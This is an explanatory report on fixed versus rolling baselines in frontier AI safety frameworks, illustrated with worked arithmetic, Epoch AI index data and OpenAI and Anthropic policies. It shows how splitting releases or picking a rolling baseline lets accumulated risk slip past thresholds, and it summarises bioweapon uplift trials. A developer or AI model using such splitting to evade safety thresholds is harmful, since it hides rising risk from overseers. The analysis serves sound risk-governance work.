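# Fixed and rolling baselines for judging the risk of new AI models

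## Marginal risk and the two kinds of baseline

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide how heavily to protect it before release. In much of this testing, the company asks how much more harm people could do with the new model than without it. The answer depends on which earlier models people are assumed to have without the new one. A fixed baseline compares the new model with the tools of a set year, such as 2023. A rolling baseline compares it with the best model already available, so the baseline moves forward with each release.

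Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help amateurs with a difficult laboratory procedure that is also a step towards a biological weapon. In this hypothetical example, 10 out of 100 amateurs complete the procedure with the tools of 2023, 38 out of 100 with last month's best public model, and 40 out of 100 with the new model. The new model therefore adds 30 successes compared with 2023 and two compared with last month, and both calculations are correct. The company would have good reason to hold the model back until strong protections are in place if it used the 2023 baseline, but could reasonably conclude that releasing it changes very little if it used last month's.

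### The terms

The *absolute risk* of a model, or of all AI systems together, is the total risk with nothing subtracted. *Marginal risk* is what remains after a subtraction:

marginal risk = (risk with the new model) − (risk in the comparison world)

The comparison world is the *baseline*. A *fixed baseline* stays at one date regardless of later models, and is called "pre-AI" if that date precedes capable AI models. A *rolling baseline* moves forward as new models appear. *Uplift*, the quantity in the laboratory example, is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the comparison tools. It is only one part of risk. Estimating the harm from 30 extra successes also requires estimating how many people would attempt the procedure, what else they would need, and how much damage a success would do.

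Companies write these comparisons into *safety frameworks*, published policies that link thresholds to safeguards. A *threshold* is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers stronger protection or a halt. *Safeguards* are the protections: training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that catch misuse, limits on access, and security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the frameworks concentrate on a few severe and irreversible harms. It also describes thresholds at which a member may pause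 deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most of these thresholds name a capability and use it as a stand-in for risk. Frameworks therefore tend to introduce the baseline through a word such as "uplift", without giving a figure for expected harm.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters people can download. Its developer cannot recall the copies, so once released, the model is permanently part of any later baseline that includes existing models.

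### Origins in the debate over open models

The marginal-risk approach to AI developed in a debate about open-weight models. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and co-authors, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), invited practitioners to consider the risk of these models relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this suggestion into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They noted that an open language model could generate accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that the same information was on the public internet. Researchers who did not state what they were comparing a model with could reach opposite conclusions about the same model's danger.

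In the six-step method of Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of that harm already occurs without open models and what defences society already has. The analyst then presents the evidence of added risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study might be sound as far as it went, but could not on its own show that open models had raised the risk to society.

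Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged that open models added little marginal risk when used to find flaws in software. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same models. Kapoor and colleagues also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but users could tune an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the result, and many of the models ran on a phone. Both judgments apply to the models of early 2024, and the authors expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences did.

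The paper's definition of marginal risk allowed for several baselines: "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". The differences between these grow over time, because the best closed model keeps improving while web search without AI stays roughly the same. In early 2024 an analyst of biological risk could largely ignore the differences, because two studies that the paper cites had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Once models do give an advantage, a baseline that includes existing models differs from one that doesn't, and the analyst has to choose between them.

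### Why developers measure differences

Some industries do set limits on absolute risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

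AI developers have no comparable figures for catastrophe. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the London nonprofit GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI): catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence for estimating their probability. A comparison can still be informative when both probabilities are uncertain. In the laboratory example, a tester can learn that the new model adds two successes to last month's 38 without knowing how likely a biological attack is.

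Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have failed to anticipate many possible catastrophes and so have no complete list of events to assign probabilities to. Subtracting a baseline does not solve this problem. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their own method covers only known risks.

Some researchers also prefer to measure differences in risk where the stakes are ordinary. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when nobody knows the right answers. Those answers may arrive late, cost too much to collect, or never become known, but an organisation deciding whether to switch still needs to know whether switching adds risk.

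For catastrophic risks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate marginal risk. Modellers first estimate each parameter of a scenario as if nobody used large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. They draw on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and at least one expert in the relevant field reviews every scenario in full. They then add language models to the scenario, and the marginal risk is the increase over the first estimate. This method depends on long records from before language models were in use. A modeller using a rolling baseline would have much less history to work from, because there is hardly any record of a world with last month's models. In a laboratory, the rolling comparison is often easier because testers can run the old and new models on the same task.

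Marginal risk suits some dangers better than others. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) usually prefer it where AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks, as distinct from dangers that AI would create, such as a rogue AI system. The quantitative modellers make a similar exception for loss of control over AI, because a world without language models has no such risk to subtract. Marginal and absolute risk are therefore equal for this danger when measured against a pre-AI baseline, but they can differ against a rolling baseline because existing models may already carry some of the risk.

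Koessler and colleagues also warn against stating the increase as a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, but reporting only the percentage hides this difference.

### Four possible baselines

Williams and colleagues list four baselines that an assessor of advanced AI might use. They do not label these as fixed or rolling, but most are easy to classify.

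Human performance on a specific task is a fixed baseline if the people tested work without AI. If they can use their usual AI assistants, their scores rise as the assistants improve, and it becomes a rolling baseline. Such details of the test matter, and Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that researchers must make human comparisons more rigorous and report them more openly before anyone can draw meaningful conclusions from them.

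The simplest fixed baseline is the state of the world at an earlier date. Williams and colleagues give the example of comparing a current model with the models available in 2023.

A company's previous model is a rolling baseline that advances at the company's own pace. The UK government's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

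A company can also compare its model with a competitor's, which is a rolling baseline that the company does not control. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

A company that includes existing AI in its baseline must also decide whose AI to count. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, each release raises the baseline and makes the company's later models look less risky.

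### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The paper that drew the distinction most sharply came from Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, at ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), part of a large machine-learning conference. It has circulated under two titles. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, is the same work that Williams and colleagues cite as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*

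Chen and Alaga's pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. The name is a little loose, because a 2023 baseline can include AI models such as Meta's language model LLaMA, released that March, though they are much weaker than today's. Chen and Alaga's post-AI baseline is a rolling baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. These need not be the most capable models, since a somewhat weaker model with no safeguards may help an attacker more than a stronger one that refuses. A company that compares a new model only with its own predecessor could therefore be using a rolling baseline well below the post-AI baseline.

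Williams and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that developers had adopted and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline applied. Two of the excerpts they reprint, both from February 2025, illustrate the problem. Microsoft committed to considering the uplift a model provides over currently available tools and information, explicitly including open-weight models, so its baseline rolls. Amazon wrote of uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If "existing tools" includes recently released chatbots, Amazon's baseline rolls too. If it means search engines and the published literature, the baseline is close to a pre-AI one. The same model could therefore fall on either side of Amazon's threshold depending on the reading. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found developers using a mixture of baselines, with no shared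 one across organisations.

The paper's main claim is that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model may look safe as a small addition to what exists, while the additions together become unacceptably dangerous. In the laboratory example, ten successive models that each add three successes would take the amateurs from 10 to 40, but no single comparison would show an increase of more than three. Chen and Alaga therefore ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about risk factors, and to be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

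A few months earlier, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had also warned that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. It objected most strongly to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

A rolling baseline can hide a growing total risk, but the total grows only if the risk from earlier models persists. That is most likely for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them. It is less likely for a closed model whose developer later restricts or retires it, or when defences against the threat have improved. The post-AI comparison also has some merit, because a company deciding whether to release a model cannot undo its rivals' releases, and its decision affects only the risk that its own model adds to the existing world. Chen and Alaga's objection applies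 when developers treat a small increase as evidence that the total is acceptable.

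## How the baseline decides whether a threshold is crossed

Chen and Alaga warned that many small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable total that no single comparison shows. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens, as well as a different weakness in fixed baselines.

### The two tests

Let R(t) be the risk after release number t, and let R(0) be the risk in the baseline year, before any of these releases. Let T be the increase in risk that counts as crossing the threshold. With a fixed baseline, release t crosses the threshold if

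R(t) − R(0) ≥ T

With a rolling baseline, it crosses the threshold if

R(t) − M(t − 1) ≥ T

where M(t − 1) is the highest of the earlier values R(0), R(1), …, R(t − 1).

M(t − 1) can never be lower than R(0), because R(0) is one of those earlier values. If T is the same in both tests, a release that crosses the rolling threshold therefore always crosses the fixed one as well. The reverse is not true. Suppose every release raises the risk, so that the highest earlier value is always the previous one. The rolling steps then add up as follows:

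[R(1) − R(0)] + [R(2) − R(1)] + … + [R(n) − R(n − 1)] = R(n) − R(0)

In the sum of the rolling steps, each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel, which leaves the fixed difference. If every step is smaller than T, no release crosses the rolling threshold. But the total increase after n releases can be anything up to just under n × T, so with enough releases the risk can pass any level. This assumes that the risks from separate models accumulate, which depends on the danger in question.

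Risk can also fall, but M does not fall with it, because M is the highest earlier value. Suppose better defences bring the risk down from 5 to 2, and the next model raises it to 4.5. That model adds 2.5 to the current risk, but it does not cross a rolling threshold of any size because 4.5 is below the earlier high of 5. A developer that wants to know how much its release adds to current risk should subtract the latest value instead of M.

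The tests apply at two points in a typical safety framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first check whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if they deployed it without further safeguards. If it does, they then decide whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. The Forum places the choice between the two baselines mainly at this second stage. At either stage, R must mean the same thing on both sides of the subtraction, because a developer that measured older models without safeguards and its new model with them would understate the increase.

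### Ten equal releases

In an invented series, the risk starts at 1, each of ten releases adds 0.8, and T is 2.

| Release | Risk | Increase over R(0) | Crosses fixed threshold? | Increase over previous high | Crosses rolling threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | No | 0.8 | No |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | No | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | Yes | 0.8 | No |
| 4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | Yes | 0.8 | No |
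| 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | Yes | 0.8 | No |

The third release crosses the fixed threshold, and so does every release after it. No release crosses the rolling threshold, although the total increase after the tenth is four times T. A hundred such releases would add 80 and still not cross it. If R(0) were moved forward once a year, which releases crossed the threshold would depend on how many came out each year.

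This result depends on each step staying below T. If each release instead raised the risk by 20%, the steps would grow as the total grew. Starting again from 1, the seventh release would cross the fixed threshold, with the risk at 3.6, but the rolling threshold would not be crossed until the fourteenth, with the risk at 12.8. A rolling test can therefore catch this kind of growth, but later than a fixed test would.

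### A replay on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

AI developers have no agreed risk figures to replace these invented numbers, but a long series of capability scores does exist. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Replaying the two baseline tests on this index can show how they behave when the steps have realistic sizes, but not whether any model was dangerous, because the index measures general capability and not risk.

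In Epoch AI's table, which uses data from 1 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of 126.19. Seventeen later models set a new record on release, the last being Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 in June 2026. If GPT-4 is the fixed baseline and T is 10 points, a model crosses the fixed threshold at 136.19. OpenAI's o1-mini crossed it in September 2024 with a score of 136.64, and every later record-setter exceeded it by more.

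No model crossed a 10-point rolling threshold, even though the record rose by 36.3 points in total. The largest step was 6.64 points, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record. OpenAI's o1 added 6.03 points three months later. The largest step since then was 3.16 points, by GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, too late for that table. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166. That is about 40 points above GPT-4 but only about 3.5 above Claude Fable 5, even ignoring every model released between Fable 5 and Astra.

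The verdicts also depend on the size of T. The table below applies other thresholds to the same scores.

| T, in index points | First record-setter at least T above GPT-4 | Record steps of at least T, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 8 |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3 |
| 6 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 2 |
| 10 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 0 |
| 20 | o3, April 2025 | 0 |
| 30 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 0 |

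A rolling threshold of 6 points would have flagged the two models that began OpenAI's line of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. No model would have crossed a rolling threshold of 10 points. A developer effectively disables a threshold designed for a fixed baseline by applying it to a rolling one without lowering it.

The pace of releases explains why. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier 2026 edition of the index, it calculated that the models that took the lead after GPT-4 held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the record rises by roughly 2 points in seven weeks. Beating the previous record by 10 points would take more than eight months of progress in a single release.

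The replay also depends on using a single overall score. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra 2 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the full index but 3 points below it on software engineering (164 to 167). In a rolling comparison of the two, Astra therefore counts as an advance overall but not in software engineering. A developer worried about cyberattacks would need a measure of skill at cyberattacks.

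The index does not measure practical usefulness either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the top scores on the index.

### Release schedules and the number of developers

A developer can avoid crossing a rolling threshold by releasing a large advance in parts. In the invented series, one release that added 2.4 would cross a threshold of 2, but three releases that each added 0.8 would not, even though the risk ends at the same level. The rolling test allows this unless the rule also limits how quickly one release may follow another.

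OpenAI's models of late 2024 are a real example, if the baseline is the company's own best earlier model. The o1 model, released in December 2024, scored 142.67 on Epoch's index. The best version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model without the new reasoning training, scored 129.36. If o1 had been OpenAI's first reasoning model, its 13.3-point gain would have crossed a 10-point threshold. But OpenAI had already released o1-mini in September, so the advance came in two steps, of 7.6 and 6.0 points, and neither crossed the threshold. This threshold is hypothetical and did not influence OpenAI's schedule, but a real one would give a company a reason to release an intermediate model.

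If the baseline were the best model from any company, dividing the advance between OpenAI's releases would have mattered less in this case, because rivals' releases had already divided it. Without OpenAI's September models, the best model available just before o1 would have been Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.16. The o1 model would have beaten it by 7.5 points, still short of the 10-point threshold.

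More developers also means more permitted risk. If each of N developers makes k releases a year, and each release may add anything below T, then together they may add almost N × k × T a year. With T at 2, one developer that releases twice a year can add almost 4, and six such developers can add almost 24. The developers might take turns, each measuring from the latest rival model, or they might all release on the same day and measure from the same baseline. Every one of them stays within its limit in both cases. The same-day case is harder to notice, because no developer's baseline includes the models that the others are about to release. (The sum is smaller if the models help the same attackers do the same things.)

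OpenAI made twelve of the seventeen models that set records on Epoch's index, Anthropic made three and Google DeepMind made two. Anthropic's three models raised the record by a total of 2.3 points, and Google DeepMind's two raised it by 4.7. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each truthfully report that their own record-setting models had moved the frontier by less than 5 points in more than three years, although the frontier had moved by 36 points in that time.

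The opposite error can occur when a company that has fallen behind compares a new model only with its own last one. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 152.56, 19.5 points above the company's previous best, Llama 4 Maverick, and would have crossed a 10-point threshold. But GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55, had already been available for a month, so Muse Spark did not raise the best capability on the market. It could still have added risk in other ways, for example if its safeguards had been weaker.

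### Differences and ratios

Both tests subtract one risk from another. A framework could divide instead and require stronger safeguards when a model raises the risk by, for example, 50%. A rolling baseline can still miss a series of small increases, which compound in this case. If ten releases each raise the risk by 20%, the risk reaches 6.2 times its starting level, but no release crosses the 50% threshold. Against a fixed baseline, the third release crosses it, because the risk is then 73% above the starting level.

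Whether an increase in risk is measured by subtracting or dividing can also determine whether a single release crosses the threshold. In the invented series with equal steps, the first and tenth releases each add 0.8 to the risk. The first takes it from 1 to 1.8, an increase of 80%, and the tenth takes it from 8.2 to 9.0, an increase of about 10%. Under a rolling limit of 50%, only the first release crosses the threshold. A developer that kept adding the same amount of risk would find the test easier to pass each time, because the same increase would be divided by a larger total.

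Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as a count of deaths or successful attacks, and Epoch's index has no true zero. In both 2026 editions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, which suggests that Epoch uses those two models to fix the scale. Adding 100 to every score would change every ratio but leave the differences the same, so it would be meaningless to say that o1-mini was 5% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

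A threshold defined as a difference from the baseline can become impossible to cross when the measure has a maximum. In the laboratory example, suppose that 85 of the 100 amateurs already succeed with the best available model. A new model can add at most 15 successes, so no future model could cross a threshold of 20 additional successes over a rolling baseline. With a fixed baseline of 10 successes, any model that helped at least 30 of the amateurs succeed would cross the same threshold.

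### Measurement error

Epoch's table gives a 90% confidence interval for most models, which the discussion so far has ignored by treating the scores as exact. Many of these intervals are wider than the gap between one record score and the next. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.78 to 130.06, more than 9 points.

This makes it uncertain when a model first crossed the fixed threshold, but only for a short time. The best estimate puts o1-mini 10.45 points above GPT-4, but the gap could be as small as about 3 points if o1-mini's score were at the low end of its interval and GPT-4's at the high end. By December 2024 the crossing was no longer in doubt, because the low end of o1's interval is 10.9 points above the high end of GPT-4's. An error of a few points matters less as the record moves further from a fixed baseline.

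With a rolling baseline the error matters every time, because each comparison is with a nearby model. Only five of the seventeen record-setters have an interval wholly above the previous record score, and three of those five intervals still overlap with the previous record-holder's interval. Overlapping intervals leave the size of most steps in doubt, and sometimes their direction, though they do not prove that two models are equal. For example, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 in the September table, but in the earlier 2026 edition it scored 161.00 against 161.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro and so set no record.

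The editions differ because Epoch re-estimates all scores as it adds benchmarks and models. Most record-setters' scores change by less than half a point, but Fable 5's moved by 1.5 points. The score of xAI's Grok 4.20, which was never a record-setter, moved by more than 2. Such changes can also affect a fixed test when a model is close to the threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview was 10.03 points above GPT-4 in the earlier edition and 9.58 in the later one. The date of the crossing stays the same because o1-mini, released on the same day, crossed the threshold in both editions.

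When tests involve people, a rolling comparison can require many more participants than a fixed one. Suppose that each figure in the laboratory example comes from a separate group of 100 people. The gain over last month's model, from 38 to 40, then has a margin of error of about 14 points. The gain over 2023, from 10 to 40, has a margin of about 11 points, so it is clearly real. To detect the smaller gain reliably by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 9,300 people in each group, compared with about 30 for the larger gain.

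A developer that treated every statistically insignificant difference as no increase could therefore miss most of a large increase that built up over many models. If ten successive models each added three successes in a trial with 100 people in each group, any given increase would probably be statistically insignificant. The developer could detect the overall increase by keeping the old results and comparing the tenth model with the first.

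Measurement error also tends to raise the rolling baseline, because the highest of many uncertain scores often belongs to a model that scored too high by chance. M then overstates how good the best earlier model was, and the next model looks like a smaller advance than it is. Retesting the earlier model alongside the new one reduces this bias.

### After a model has crossed a fixed threshold

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. Once the frontier has crossed the threshold, later frontier models also cross it unless risk falls, and eventually much weaker models do too. On Epoch's index, the last model to fall short of GPT-4's score plus 10 points was Mistral's Magistral Small, in June 2025. All the 2026 models in the table are above that threshold, from Google's Gemma 4 31B at 142.40 points to Claude Fable 5 at 162.48. The fixed test doesn't distinguish between these two models, although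 they are 20 points apart.

That answer may still be correct. If a model scoring 136 needed strong safeguards, then models scoring 142 and 162 need them too, and it is no reason to relax them that many models have passed 136. But a yes-or-no answer no longer helps a developer decide which of its models needs the most protection, or whether the latest one needs more than the last. Publishing the measured increase along with the answer keeps some of that information, since Fable 5 is 36 points above GPT-4 and Gemma 4 is only 16 above it.

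A developer can also set several fixed thresholds at rising levels, each with stricter safeguards. The baseline stays the same, and only T changes. Epoch's table lists 17 models from July and August 2026. All are at least 10 points above GPT-4, but only seven are at least 30 points above it, so a 30-point threshold still distinguishes between them. OpenAI recently announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, one of the higher thresholds in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

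Each higher threshold works only for a time. The record score on the index rose from 10 to 20 points above GPT-4 in seven months, and from 20 to 30 points above it in less than ten months. A developer that relies on a series of thresholds has to define the next one and prepare its safeguards before its models reach it.

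## Measuring a new model against a fixed year

In practice, a developer has to estimate R(0), the risk in the baseline year, which we have so far treated as known. The developer writes a year into its policy and then estimates how well people would have done with that year's tools, which gets harder as time passes.

### 2021 in OpenAI's framework

The year 2021 appears twice in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework. The first mention is in the conditions a danger must meet before OpenAI tests for it at every major release. One condition is that the danger is "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools but without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" as an example. The wording is slightly inconsistent, since "currently" and "existing" refer to the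 present, not 2021, but excluding frontier AI limits how much the two readings can differ.

The second mention matters more because it is part of a threshold. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI also requires the help to be "counterfactual", so help the novice could have got from the 2021 tools does not count. A model at this level needs stronger security, and OpenAI will not release it without safeguards against misuse.

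OpenAI doesn't tie all its thresholds to a fixed year. For example, a model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. The higher "Critical" level for biology has no comparison year either. OpenAI reserves Critical for threats without a ready precedent, such as a highly dangerous new pathogen, so there is little comparable risk from any earlier year to subtract.

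OpenAI added the fixed year after its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which gave a model the lowest level of biological risk if its information was about as useful as "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". Read literally, that earlier baseline rolls forward as search engines improve, and would now include the AI-written answers that many of them show above their results.

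OpenAI may soon change the wording again. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the definition of Critical from the April 2025 version.

### 2023 in Anthropic's policy

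Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a similar threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed they had funding and up to a year, but started without specialist expertise.

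Anthropic explained in a footnote that it chose to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 because it wanted to understand how much risk the current generations of frontier models were creating. It acknowledged there that the comparison was hard to make in practice and said the year served to clarify what the threshold meant.

The policy used 2023 as the baseline for its capability threshold but gave no date for the test of safeguards. Once a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to show that attackers could not get information from the protected system that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools". A developer could therefore have measured the model's capability against 2023 and the strength of its safeguards against the present.

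By July 2026, Anthropic had moved the fixed year to a different threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer names a year in the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already applies its stronger protections to that danger and has committed to maintaining or improving them, so fewer decisions there depend on a comparison with 2023.

The year now appears in the threshold for novel weapons, those that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with an example, "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". OpenAI also first mentioned 2021 as an example.

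Without the footnote, a model might not cross the threshold if an earlier model already had. Suppose one model can replace the specialist and a better one comes out six months later. If "otherwise" meant a world with the first model in it, the team would already be able to do without the specialist, so the second model would replace nobody. The footnote makes 2023 the point of comparison, so both models cross the threshold.

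### What the chosen years let in

OpenAI mentions 2021 twice and gives no reason for choosing it either time. One plausible reason is that 2021 came before ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public after OpenAI released it in November 2022. But researchers in 2021 could already use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

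A 2023 baseline includes much more, such as GPT-4 and, by the end of the year, several rival chatbots and capable open-weight models. The baseline also depends on how a tester interprets each policy's wording. Anthropic's 2025 phrase "2023-level online resources" left open whether a chatbot was an online resource. The 2026 wording settles that but doesn't specify a month, and the best model of January 2023 was considerably weaker than the best of December.

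For biological risk, the difference between the two years may be small. If the early studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited were right that chatbots gave no significant advantage over the internet, people with 2023's chatbots would have done about as well as people with 2021's search engines. Suppose that in the laboratory example 8 out of 100 amateurs succeed with the tools of 2021 and 10 with those of 2023. If 40 succeed with a new model, it adds 32 successes to the 2021 baseline or 30 to the 2023 baseline, a difference that hardly matters. But 40 is 5 times the 2021 baseline and only 4 times the 2023 one, so a threshold set as a ratio is more sensitive to the choice of year.

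### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually estimate uplift by running a trial with people. In its first framework, OpenAI sketched one called "GPT vs search", in which biology students and professional biologists would write instructions for making a dangerous agent. Some would have only a search engine, and others would also have a GPT model. Graders would score the instructions for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The sketch contained only placeholders for the results, but later trials have the same basic design.

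The testers recruit people who resemble the attacker that the threshold describes. If the threshold concerns novices, a trial with virology professors could understate the model's effect, because the professors may already know what novices could learn from it. The testers then randomly assign participants to a control group, which gets only the internet, or to a group that gets the internet and the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who don't.

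Testers should use the most helpful version of the model. Anthropic required tests on versions without safety training that could hide a capability, because attackers might steal the weights or trick the model into answering. A trial with the public version would measure the model and its safeguards together, which helps in deciding whether to release it but does not show whether the model itself meets the threshold.

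Participants next attempt a task that stands in for the attack, since testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. The task may be a written plan or a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. Graders score the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The testers then subtract the control group's average score from the other group's, or divide one by the other.

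If the score has a maximum, the ratio is limited, just as the difference is. It cannot exceed four if the control group averages 25 out of 100, or two if the control group averages 50. If a developer sets a threshold of "three times the internet-only score" and later runs the trial on an easier task or with better-informed participants, the control group may score so high that no model can reach the threshold.

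A developer needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic's rule in 2025 was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under the opposite rule, a developer would add protections only after proving uplift, and an inconclusive small trial would count in favour of release.

### A planning trial and a laboratory trial

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described it in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders used a detailed list of the steps a workable plan would need.

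The control group averaged 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Opus 4 raised the score by 38 percentage points, to about 2.5 times the control group's. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, and released the model under its stronger protections, as its rule on the burden of proof required.

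The trial was small, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not 2.5 times as likely to work, because someone can know every step and still fail in the lab. The control group also had the 2025 internet, although the policy called for the 2023 internet. If the same people would have scored only 20% with 2023 resources, the uplift that counts toward the threshold was more than three times, not 2.5.

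In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material.

Only four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not have reliably detected even a large effect, so this result is only weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

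The separate tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. In cell culture, which involves keeping living cells growing outside the body, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their success.

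The 2.5 from one trial and the 1.4 from the other are not estimates of the same quantity. They come from different models, participants and tasks, and one is a ratio of marks while the other is a ratio of success rates. Still, we would expect such a difference if language models help more with planning than with handling cells and pipettes. A developer that relies on written plans to judge risk may overstate the danger from novices, at least for models of that period.

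The laboratory result is also becoming outdated. No comparable trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published, and GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025. When a trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, several newer models can easily overtake the ones it tested before the results are published.

### How the control group ages

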